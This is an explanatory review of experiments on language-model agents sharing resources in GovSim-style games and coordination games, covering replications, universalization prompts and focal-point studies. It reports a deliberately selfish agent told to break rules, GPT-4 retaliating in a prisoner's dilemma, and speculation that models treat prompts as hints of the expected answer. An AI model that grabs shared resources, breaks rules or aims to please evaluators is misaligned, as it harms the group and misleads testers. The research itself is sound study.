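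The researchers also ran the four models with a survival rate above 10 per cent without any discussion. Over-usage rose by 21 to 22 percentage points, while survival time fell by about a month, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). At the lake, GPT-4o's agents still survived all twelve months without discussion, but 32 per cent of their catches were too large, up from 0.35 per cent. Some of the average increase may come from the way the researchers computed over-usage. All of Llama-2-70B's agents took the same 20 tons in the one month they fished, so their over-usage should be either 0 or 100 per cent, but the reported figure is 60. If this problem affected only the runs with conversation, the true increase is smaller, though GPT-4o's change looks too large to be an artefact.

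The conversations contained little conflict. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify what the agents said, and it labelled 54 per cent as negotiation, 45 per cent as information or proposals, and only 1 per cent as excuses or punishment. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 72 of 100 statements, so these figures are approximate. They suggest that agents mostly used conversation to settle on a limit rather than to discipline one another.

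In a separate experiment, a deliberately selfish newcomer joined the same game after four GPT-4o agents had spent three months with the chance to establish a cooperative routine. Its instructions were to make money, to break rules if necessary, and not to care whether the lake had fish in the future. GPT-4o's survival rate over the three versions fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, or from eight runs out of 15 to five. Average equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 per cent.

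All five surviving runs were at the lake, where the newcomer caused no collapses. It did damage only at the pasture and the river, where GPT-4o already failed in most runs without a newcomer. The river runs lasted 3.4 months on average, so they typically collapsed almost as soon as the newcomer started producing. Skill and willingness interact here, because one greedy agent did the most harm to groups that were already struggling to manage the resource. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts also told the original four agents that they cared about their village.

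In one published conversation, the newcomer had just caught 40 of the group's 80 tons. When the others objected, it offered to discuss a more balanced approach. In another run, it fished heavily when it arrived and then cut back. Neither response fits the selfish benchmark, because a patient selfish agent would have protected the lake from the start, and one that cared nothing for the future would have ignored the complaints. Still, the newcomer's greed was easy to see because its catch was far larger than anyone else's, and it would have been harder to identify in a group of five equally greedy copies.

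### Why exactly 20 tons?

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model and found the same pattern of successes and failures. It also tested newer models, including GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run, with each agent taking exactly 20 tons.

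Because rationing is random, it rarely splits the catch exactly equally. If all five agents request very large amounts, each catches 20 tons on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the expected equality is about 90 per cent. Llama-3-70B scored 88 per cent at the lake in the original study, so its agents may well have asked for far more than 20 tons. Llama-2-70B scored exactly 100 per cent in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini did the same in all of its runs, so their agents almost certainly asked for 20 tons each.

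Again, the figure fits an attempt at a fair split that ignored breeding, but there are two objections to this reading. The first is that five copies of the same model, given nearly identical prompts at temperature zero, will tend to choose the same number whatever their motive, so only the size of the catches, not their equality, is evidence of a wish to be fair. Twenty is far less than the 60 that a greedy agent with restrained partners would want, but it is also a round, moderate-looking number that a model might pick without dividing anything by five. The second objection is that a firm norm of equal sharing should have survived translation, yet when Curvo and colleagues translated the instructions into Japanese, equality dropped to 54 per cent, although GPT-4o-mini still emptied the lake in a month.

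The other objection comes from the agents' own explanations, which can sound greedy. In one run, a single GPT-4o-mini agent fished alongside four agents on DeepSeek-V3, a larger Chinese model. It took 20 tons while the others took 10, and later told them, "I thought it might help me get ahead". But it was replying to a partner who had just said he understood its wish to maximise its income, so it may only have adopted the motive it was offered. In another conversation, when a partner just asked why it had taken 20 tons, the agent described the catch as a balance between maximising its own share and leaving enough fish for everyone.

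The second explanation is plausible because an agent that takes 20 tons and overlooks the other four fishermen will expect 80 tons to remain, which is more than enough to refill the lake. So GPT-4o-mini may have been trying to divide the lake fairly, ignoring its partners' catches, or seeking a little more than the rest. Changing the number of fishermen would help distinguish these explanations. With ten agents, one that divided the whole lake equally would ask for 10 tons, while one that had settled on a moderate number would probably still ask for about 20.

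### Mixed groups

Curvo and colleagues then varied the number of GPT-4o-mini agents in a group to see whether better models could rescue weaker ones. They ran each combination three times.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.3 |
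| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 3.7 |

When one or two GPT-4o-mini agents fished with DeepSeek-V3, they overfished in the first month, then cut their catches after their partners proposed a limit of 10 tons. A competent selfish agent would have had good reason to keep exploiting its restrained partners. The change is easier to explain if GPT-4o-mini hadn't known the limit, although a model that tends to agree with its partners' proposals would have behaved the same way.

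The better models also made a mistake in one of these conversations. The group had taken 60 tons in the first month, so the lake would grow back only to 80. One DeepSeek-V3 agent recommended catching 10 tons each, reasoning that this would leave 50 tons to double to 100. That would be correct for a full lake, but in a lake of 80 tons the sustainable catch is 40, or 8 each. The group reached a fair and sincere agreement, but the number they agreed on was too high. They took 46 tons in the second month, which left 34 to grow back to 68.

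DeepSeek-V3 agents later reduced their catches enough to save the lake when they had only one weak partner. The groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents did not, although GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record on its own. If all five agents had kept to 10 tons each after the first month, the stock would have fallen from 100 tons to 80, 60 and 20, and they would have emptied the lake in the fourth month. The groups survived for an average of 3.7 months, which is close to that. A rigid limit would explain the collapse without bad faith by the four GPT-4-turbo agents, since a catch that is sustainable in a full lake becomes destructive once someone else has depleted it.

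### Taking out the trash

The same researchers also reversed the game. Trash builds up in a house shared by five housemates, and each decides how much to take out, which uses its own time. If the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. The arithmetic mirrors the lake game's, but a selfish agent now does too little instead of taking too much.

Eight of the eleven models kept the house livable for twelve months in every run, but only three of the eleven had preserved the lake. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models were among those that failed at the lake but succeeded in the house. If they were generally unwilling to make sacrifices for the group, we would expect them to have left the trash to their housemates.

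Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain. A simpler possibility is that the same crude rule works in one game and fails in the other. An agent that takes an equal share of everything will deplete the lake but help clear the house. The models' success with trash is therefore good evidence that they aren't generally selfish, but poor evidence that they have foresight.

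The wording may have mattered as well. Agents in the house sometimes proposed taking turns, which those at the lake never did, perhaps because the models had learned from human texts that people share household chores this way. In one run, though, DeepSeek-V3 agents in the house agreed to take out at least 15 units each but took out between 7 and 14. They apologised and discussed lowering the minimum to 12. Some may have been shirking, but the house stayed livable, so the target may also have been higher than necessary.

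### Results for later models

Later experiments soon contradicted the original finding that only the largest models could preserve the lake. DeepSeek-V3 preserved it in every run of Curvo and colleagues' experiment, and its agents caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons each. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. These outperformed both general-purpose models of similar size and their own baseline counterparts. The second comparison is better evidence for a skill deficit than a correlation across unrelated models, but it isn't conclusive, because reasoning training can change how a model interprets its role as well as how well it plans.

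Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that some small recent models could also reach a sustainable equilibrium. The best example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Llama-2-70B, with five times as many parameters, had emptied the lake in a month. Size had been a proxy for an ability that better training could produce in a smaller model.

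In a related game, the equal-power version of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, up to a limit of $120. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B preserved the pool in all five of their runs, but OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did so in only two. Training a model to reason therefore does not guarantee restraint. The game is also more forgiving than GovSim, because agents benefit immediately from what they leave in the pool. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point, while leaving it earns every agent 0.75 points in the same round. Agents therefore gain less from overharvesting and have a more immediate reason to consider what remains, which may be why GPT-4o-mini preserved the pool here but not the lake in GovSim.

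Newer models' results also depend on more than calculation. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They kept the rules of the lake the same but added statements to the prompts about how the agents regarded each other, how far they trusted each other's claims, or how they responded to each other's proposals. With three agents, entirely positive relations gave clearly better results than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, on a score that combined survival with other measures. Hostile relations may have made agents less willing to hold back, or may have made them expect their partners to overfish, neither of which is an error about how fish breed.

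But the same experiment shows how easily a prompt can disturb these models. When Shen and colleagues told agents that all their relations were neutral, the agents scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons than agents given no such statement. A statement of neutrality seems unlikely to make an agent greedier. It may have distracted the agents from the task or suggested that they had no reason to cooperate.

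In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models in September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. These are the most recent models with lake results. Rehm added a subsistence requirement to the lake: each agent needs 7 tons a month, and one that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, and the five agents need only 35. When the agents could talk but could not make binding rules, 72.5 per cent of the 40 runs lasted all twelve months, but only 52.5 per cent did so without any agent starving.

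These results are far better than those of most models in 2024, but they still include many avoidable failures. They probably understate what newer models can do, since five of the eight models were small or fast versions and Rehm left extended reasoning off in these runs. The subsistence requirement also gives an agent a reason to take more when it fears running short, so the failures may not all come from poor foresight.

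In a harder condition, the lake's capacity gradually declined until it could supply only 32.5 tons a month. The agents could all survive only if they saved enough in the early months to cover the later shortfall. Two of the 40 runs ended without starvation. Total supply only just matched what the agents needed, so a single month of overfishing could have caused even a group that understood the problem to fail.

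## Why universalization prompts restore cooperation

Llama-3-70B emptied the lake in the first month of every run until Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt. With that sentence, it preserved the lake for twelve months in all five runs, although the fish's breeding rate and price were unchanged. The sentence draws on universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which a person judges an action by what would happen if everyone did it. It also gives the agents a number they would otherwise have had to work out, so the improvement could come from the moral idea, the number or both.

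### How people universalize

Universalization is an old idea in philosophy. The best-known form of Kant's categorical imperative allows people to act only on principles they could want everyone to adopt. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) groups universalization with two other ways of finding terms that benefit everyone: asking what the people involved would agree to if they could negotiate, and asking what they should do jointly. Such reasoning is most useful when people cannot negotiate, which is the agents' position before their first catch.

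*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary people reason this way. (Max Kleiman-Weiner was later a lead author on the GovSim study.) Participants read about 20 vacationers at a lake where a new hook would let each of them catch far more fish. One or two people could use the hook harmlessly, but the fish would die out if more than seven did. One vacationer, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will.

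In one version, the other 19 don't want to use the hook, and 76 per cent of participants found John's plan acceptable. In the other, they would all like to use it but hold back to protect the fish, and only 44 per cent found his plan acceptable. John does no harm in either version, so someone who looked only at the consequences of his action would judge both the same. Participants who universalized would judge them differently, because if everyone felt free to use the hook, the fish would survive in the first version and die out in the second.

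The vacationers' restraint might also have suggested to participants that the community had a norm against the hook. To rule this out, Levine and colleagues kept the restraint the same and varied whether widespread use of the hook would harm the fish. John's plan was acceptable to 93 per cent of participants when widespread use would be harmless, compared with 51 per cent when it would be harmful.

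They model the probability that a person finds an action acceptable as

*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + β)).

Here *U*(0) is the group's welfare if nobody takes the action, and *U*(*n*) is its welfare if all *n* people who would like to take it do. The parameter τ sets how much the difference between the two matters, and β sets which answer the person leans towards when the difference is small. Counting only the people who want to act avoids some absurd judgments. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one is still acceptable because few people want to.

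People who universalize also seem to consider the effects on people other than the one acting. In another experiment, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would wipe out the fish if everybody used it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business. 71 per cent of participants accepted his plan when nobody else wanted the oil, but only 42 per cent did when the fishermen wanted it too.

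Not everyone reasons like this. When each participant judged the hook case with several numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always found John's plan acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the number became large enough to harm the fish. Levine and colleagues also found signs of universalization in children aged four to eleven, although most gave the same answer whether or not others wanted to act.

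The story in these experiments included how much fishing the lake could sustain, so the results show how people act when they know the limit, not whether they can work it out. The agents at the simulated lake knew how fish breed but had to calculate the limit themselves.

### What the added sentence tells the agents

Piatti and colleagues added a warning to the memory of each agent at the lake that there would be fewer fish next month "if everyone fishes more than F tons". They did the same for the shepherds and the factory owners, with similar sentences written for each scenario.

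The paper defines F as the sustainability threshold, which is a total for the whole group. Taken literally, F would be 50 tons when the lake is full, and the sentence would be useless, since five agents catching 50 tons each would need two and a half times as much fish as the lake holds. But the published sentence for the factory owners uses 10, which is one owner's equal share. The figure given to the agents at the lake was evidently an equal share too, because some groups that saw the sentence went on to catch exactly 10 tons each, month after month.

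Every month, the simulation recalculates F, which is the amount of fish the lake can replace divided by five. In a lake of 80 tons, F is 8. The DeepSeek-V3 agent missed this figure when it recommended 10 tons each after a month of overfishing. The universalization prompt gives agents the current value of F, so they don't have to work it out themselves.

The universalization sentence gives the agent a catch limit that the lake can sustain if everyone follows it, instead of asking the agent to universalize. Without the sentence, an agent planning to take 20 tons would have to ask itself what would happen if everyone did the same, multiply 20 by five, and notice that no fish would be left. It would then have to try smaller catches until it found one the lake could sustain. The sentence doesn't say that exceeding the limit would be wrong. Piatti and colleagues intended it to draw attention to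 the long-term effects of everyone's catches, which they suspected the models could not simulate for themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses the same game to study coordination without communication, calls the sentence a hint and removes it.

### Effects on survival and catches

Across the three versions of the game, adding the universalization sentence lengthened survival by about four months on average, with gains of about six months at the lake, four at the pasture and three at the river. It also raised each agent's total gain by an average of 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. These averages cover 14 models and leave out two cases in which the lake had already survived every run. The results list GPT-4 among the 14, but the changes reported for it match GPT-4-turbo's baseline, so they probably describe GPT-4-turbo.

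Individual models varied a great deal. The table gives the average number of months survived without and with the sentence:

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
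| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

None of these models recovered in all three versions, even with the sentence, which suggests they lacked more than the number. Claude-3 Haiku sustained the lake for a year but still ruined the river in about two months. Llama-3-70B recovered at the lake and the river but not at the pasture, possibly because the pasture sentence is awkwardly worded and mentions both a limit in flocks and an amount of grass. Mixtral-8x7B recovered only at the lake. A fixed level of greed doesn't explain these differences either, because the payoffs were the same in all three versions.

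GPT-4o's results at the lake show most clearly that the number itself mattered. Its agents had already preserved the lake without the sentence, but adding it raised their catch from 71 tons each to 117. If the sentence had only encouraged restraint, their catch would have fallen or stayed the same. It apparently rose because the agents now had a figure for how much they could safely take.

Curvo and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the lake experiment, with three runs for most of the original models and five for the new ones. GPT-4o's agents again increased their catches, from 71 to 116 tons each. GPT-4o-mini's agents survived twelve months instead of one and caught the full 120 tons each, so they must have taken exactly 10 tons every month. Llama-3-8B's agents survived twelve months instead of two, but caught only 66 tons each, so they didn't make full use of the lake.

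Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B still emptied the lake in the first month with the universalization sentence. But survival time measures the group's result and can hide changes in individual behavior. Without the sentence, every Llama-2 agent in the replication took more than its sustainable share. With it, about one in five of the 7B agents and three in ten of the 13B agents stayed within the limit. In the original study, the larger Llama-2-70B's survival time rose from one month to 4.5. The sentence may therefore have changed how some Llama-2 agents fished, but too few to keep the smaller models' lakes from collapsing. We can't tell from the other agents' catches whether they failed to understand the sentence or chose to ignore it.

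### The number or the principle

Two replications tried to separate the effect of the number from that of the moral idea. Silverio et al. confirmed that the original sentence also helps small, recent open models, but concluded that most of the improvement comes from its numerical instruction rather than from universalization. They also tried prompts based on other kinds of social reasoning, and those with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

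Van Erven and colleagues tested universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction, from explicit limits to more general statements. Older models benefited considerably from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the constraint was only implied. We would expect this if the older models couldn't calculate the limit and the newer ones could. The newer models' training data may also have included more discussions of overfishing, perhaps even of GovSim itself, so they may have needed less prompting to recognise the problem.

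Van Erven and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. As Le Pargneux explains it, Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Since nobody could then favour themselves, the principles should be fair.

At the lake, though, all five fishermen are in the same position, so not knowing which one it will be changes little for an agent. It could still propose that everyone take 20 tons, an impartial rule that would empty the lake in a month. A veil-of-ignorance prompt should therefore help greedy agents more than agents that are already trying to be fair but have overlooked that the fish need to breed. Silverio et al. found that abstract ethical prompts helped less than numbers, which suggests their agents were of the second kind.

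Other experiments have told agents to think about the future without giving them a safe limit. *Draining the Energy Commons*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, comes close to testing such a warning on its own. Its agents received a warning in their instructions but not the amount the group could safely draw, and they overdrew the reserve under scarcity. The vague warning was evidently not enough, but no condition also gave agents the limit, so the experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

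More structured help with looking ahead may work better. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Willis and colleagues found in 2025 that agents made to consider future consequences explicitly sustained a common pool better than agents that decided myopically. This supports poor foresight as a cause of overuse, because the agents did better without being given a moral principle. But an instruction to consider the future can also lead an agent to give it more weight, so an agent that could already foresee the collapse but cared little about it might improve too.

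Anyone who uses Piatti and colleagues' universalization sentence outside a simulation must already know the sustainable limit, and real fisheries do not come with a stated growth rule to calculate it. If models need that number to cooperate, telling them to universalize won't replace finding it.

### What a recovery can prove

A universalization prompt doesn't change any payoffs, so an agent that understood the lake perfectly and emptied it out of self-interest would have just as much reason to empty it after reading the prompt. When the prompt restores cooperation, the most natural conclusion is that the agents were missing something they needed to know.

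Llama-3-70B could already calculate the limit when asked, so the universalization sentence probably spared it a step that it tended to skip, rather than giving it an ability it lacked. GPT-4o-mini's case is less clear. It may have adopted the limit only because the prompt offered one, just as it may have followed its partners when they proposed 10 tons.

The recovery shows that selfishness alone did not cause the earlier collapse. But the agents may have been both selfish and mistaken, since a patient selfish agent with restrained partners would also use the limit.

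Universalization itself requires no concern for others either, at least among agents in identical positions. Suppose a selfish agent assumes that the other four will copy whatever it does. If it empties the lake, each agent gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards. If it takes 10 tons a month, each gets 10 tons every month. With δ again standing for the value of a ton next month relative to a ton now, restraint is better when

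10/(1 − δ) > 20, or δ > 1/2.

When the agent could take 60 tons while the others held back, it needed a discount factor δ above five sixths to prefer restraint. If the agent assumes that everyone will act as it does, it no longer has that option, so even a fairly impatient selfish agent will conserve.

*Kant-Q* (2026) applies this idea to simple learning agents in a version of the lake game. The agents are programs that learn from repeated play which catch earns the most reward, not language models. The Kant-Q algorithm learns one action for all the agents, as if each had to choose what everyone would do, and every agent ends up with 120 tons. Agents that learned separately but were rewarded for the group's total catch caught 113 tons on average and split the fish unequally. They had learned roughly how much the group should take, but not how to divide it. Universalization can therefore settle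 both the size of the catch and its division, while agents that care only about the group's total may still need help dividing it.

The sentence could help language models in the same way. An agent may know that the group should stop at 50 tons but not what its partners will do. A figure of 10 tons each gives it an obvious share to take and some reason to expect the others to take the same. The sentence doesn't indicate that the other agents received it too, but an agent might assume they did. In that case, the recovery would come partly from better coordination or less fear, not only from better foresight.

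Finally, the model may take the sentence as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Each fisherman's original instructions are to optimise his income, and a model warned about a shrinking lake could infer that the real task is conservation. GPT-4o's larger catches suggest it wasn't just obeying a call for restraint. But it could still have taken the stated limit as the expected answer, because taking 10 tons would then have satisfied the experimenter as well as earning more.

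### Control sentences

Testing different versions of the sentence could distinguish between these explanations. Each example below is written for a full lake and keeps only part of the original sentence.

| Sentence added to the prompt | What it provides | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "If 50 tons are left, the lake will be full again next month." | A fact about breeding, without an individual share | The agents had not worked out how much to leave |
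| "Imagine that every fisherman catches as much as you do." | Universalization, without a number | The agents could find the limit but had ignored the others' catches |
| "The market packs its fish in 10-ton containers." | The number, without a reason to stop there | The agents copy a number that the prompt suggests |
| "The village hopes that its fishermen will show restraint." | An expectation, without a number | The agents could find the limit but needed a reason to respect it |
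| "If everyone catches 20 tons, no fish will be left." | Universalization and a warning, without the sustainable limit | The agents could do the rest of the calculation once warned |

The sentence about containers is especially useful for checking GPT-4o-mini, whose agents had a perfect record with the original sentence. If they also took 10 tons after reading the one about containers, that record would be weak evidence that they had understood the original. The warning about 20 tons has the same form as the original but doesn't give the limit. Agents that stayed just below 20 would take 19 tons each and leave only 5 in the lake. To keep to 10, they would have to work out the limit themselves.

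Comparing agents that read the sentence about the 50 tons with agents that read the original sentence would show how hard they find it to divide the catch. If groups knew how much to leave but still overfished, researchers could ask each agent what it expected the others to take. Researchers could also give the original sentence to only one agent and tell it that the others had not seen it. That agent would know the limit but have no new reason to expect restraint from its partners.

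None of these sentences would distinguish a considerate agent from a patient selfish one, since both benefit from a healthy lake. Researchers could separate the two by telling an agent that it will leave the lake after this month, and that the others will stay and take 10 tons each whatever it does. An agent that knows the limit would then have no selfish reason to respect it. If it took 60 tons, ignorance of the limit could not explain the choice.

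## Miscoordination between agents that want the same outcome

The five fishermen could coordinate on a limit of 10 tons each, but many groups have no such number. Their members can then fail to coordinate even when they all know the facts and want the same result, because there are several good joint plans and no shared way to choose one.

When a telephone call drops out, both people may want to go on talking, but if both redial, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. The philosopher David Lewis described how people solved this problem in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the original caller rang back. A convention like this is a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it too. The opposite rule would have worked equally well, so neither person could have deduced which rule to follow from a wish to keep talking, however strong.

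### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people without a convention to follow look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. The American Economic Association describes an informal survey in which he asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. The place came to mind easily, and the students assumed the stranger would think of it too, even though it isn't an especially good place to meet.

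Focal points work less well once interests differ even slightly. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that people often coordinated on a salient label when payoffs were equal, but that very small inequalities led to frequent miscoordination.

Language models can use focal points too, though perhaps not for the same reasons as people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If *m*ⱼ of *n* respondents choose option *j*, the chance that two respondents picked at random gave the same answer is

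Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

When asked just to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. But they did only about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, when asked to coordinate with an unknown partner. This suggests that much of their agreement came from being similar, not from working out what a partner would choose.

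More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and often chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and they then did as well as people or better.

### GPT-4 and taking turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against one another and against simple scripted partners. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 10, and the other gets nothing.

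One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round. It ended with 90 points, 18 more than if it had gone back to cooperating, while its partner got 10 instead of 82. Retaliation explains GPT-4's play better than simple selfishness does, although some of it looks selfish. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this partner would do, it defected from the start, as a competent selfish player would. But against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-4 never defected, even in the last round, where it would have gained two points at no risk. It also began to cooperate again after the researchers mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

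The Battle of the Sexes is closer to a coordination problem. A couple would rather go out together than separately, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues therefore programmed a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so the two players chose the same option in only five.

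Akata and colleagues describe the play of the models they tested as "selfish and uncoordinated", but here the two descriptions conflict. GPT-4 earned 50 points and would have earned 85 by following its partner, because going to its less preferred event with the partner earns 7 points in a round and going alone to its favourite earns none. A selfish player might hold out for a few rounds in the hope that the partner would give in, but GPT-4 held out until the end even though its partner never did.

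GPT-4 had recognised the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. But it didn't use this knowledge when choosing its own move. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before each choice, it began to alternate in round 5 and matched its partner in eight rounds out of ten, which works out at 71 points. Following the partner was in GPT-4's own interest, so the improvement doesn't require any greater concern for the partner.

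The prompt did not always help, however. When the scripted partner was listed as player 1 and GPT-4 as player 2, they matched in only three rounds with the prompt, compared with five without it. An experiment with 195 people gives stronger evidence that the prompt helps. People who played the Battle of the Sexes against the prompted GPT-4 coordinated more often and scored higher than those who played against the ordinary version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no difference to people's scores.

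Players who are considerate of each other can also fail to coordinate. Akata and colleagues also paired the alternating script with itself. Each copy opened with the other's favourite, and both then switched every round, so they never chose the same event and scored nothing. Two stubborn players who always chose their own favourites also scored nothing. An observer could not have identified the considerate pair from the scores alone.

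### Two robots and eight balls

Teams of AI agents often consist of several copies of the same model. These copies tend to reason alike, which helps when they have to make the same choice but hurts when they have to make different ones. *Theory of Scene* calls this the symmetry trap and tests it with two robots that have ten steps to clear eight balls from a table. In each step, both robots reach for a ball at the same time, without exchanging messages. One robot has to take a light ball alone, and if both reach for it, neither gets it. Both robots have to lift a heavy ball together. They know which balls are which, and their instructions say that they are a team.

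Suppose both robots draw their choices from one shared probability distribution, in which ball *k* has probability *p*ₖ. The chance that they reach for the same ball is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ *p*ₖ². This sum is smallest when all eight balls are equally likely:

8 × (1/8)² = 1/8.

They will therefore pick different balls at most 87.5 per cent of the time, whatever model, prompt or sampling temperature they share. Each time they succeed, two fewer light balls remain and a collision becomes more likely. The chance of clearing the table in four steps, the fewest possible, is at most

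7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Despite this limit, the robots can collide a few times and still finish, because they have ten steps. By the same calculation, two robots that chose at random among the remaining light balls would finish in time in about 98 per cent of attempts. The language models did much worse because their choices were far from random. With an ordinary reasoning prompt and the temperature at zero, they never cleared a table of light balls. Both chose the same ball, made the same change after the collision, and collided again. With heavy balls, however, choosing at random would almost always fail, since the robots would have to pick the same ball eight times in ten steps.

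The researchers compared several ways of prompting the robots, all using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a temperature of 0.7. They also ran versions with drones surveying areas and robots searching rooms. The table shows how often the team finished in time, as a percentage of 150 attempts at each type of task.

| What the prompt asks for | Light only | Heavy only | Four of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
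| The most useful action | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| The option that stands out | 47.3 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| A prediction of the partner, then a response to it | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| A division of labour read from the scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, also called Theory of Scene. Each robot first works out whether each ball needs both robots or only one. It then puts the balls in an order that its partner can also derive, such as their order in the scene's list. Both robots go to the first heavy ball, and they split the light balls according to their roles as leader and follower, which are the only difference between them.

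The robots needed labels to coordinate reliably with light balls. When both had the same description and the temperature was set to zero, their success rate fell to 0.7 per cent, although they still used the new method. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised it to 92.7 per cent, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100. With heavy balls, they succeeded every time even without labels. But a label only helps an agent that bases its choice on it, and the robots with the ordinary reasoning prompt didn't, although they were also called leader and follower.

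### Why predicting a copy fails

Suppose two identical robots face a table of light balls, and each predicts that the other will reach for the red one. To avoid a collision, each reaches for the blue one instead, and they collide there. If two agents make the same prediction and avoid the predicted ball in the same way, their prediction will always be wrong. If the balls are so heavy that lifting one takes both robots, each predicts that the other will reach for red and does the same, so both predictions are correct.

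The robots' prediction accuracy fits this account. Robots that predicted their partner were right over 90 per cent of the time with heavy balls. With light balls, they were right 34 per cent of the time in the first step and about 30 per cent afterwards, so seeing the partner's earlier moves did not help. Robots nearly always succeeded with heavy balls without predicting, so they had the least need for prediction in the task where it was most accurate.

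Prediction still raised success with light balls from 40.7 to 72.7 per cent. Sampling is partly random, so two copies sometimes make different predictions. Even a wrong prediction does no harm if it leads them to different balls. The same variation probably explains why prediction lowered success with heavy balls by ten percentage points.

Telling an agent that its partner is a copy doesn't solve the problem either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from her partner, Bob, who has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob will see, but they have not agreed whether it means cat or dog. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees them 5 points if Bob then names the animal he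 sees.

GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials. After the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5 per cent. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. It acted as if the two copies shared a natural code, but it had no consistent code.

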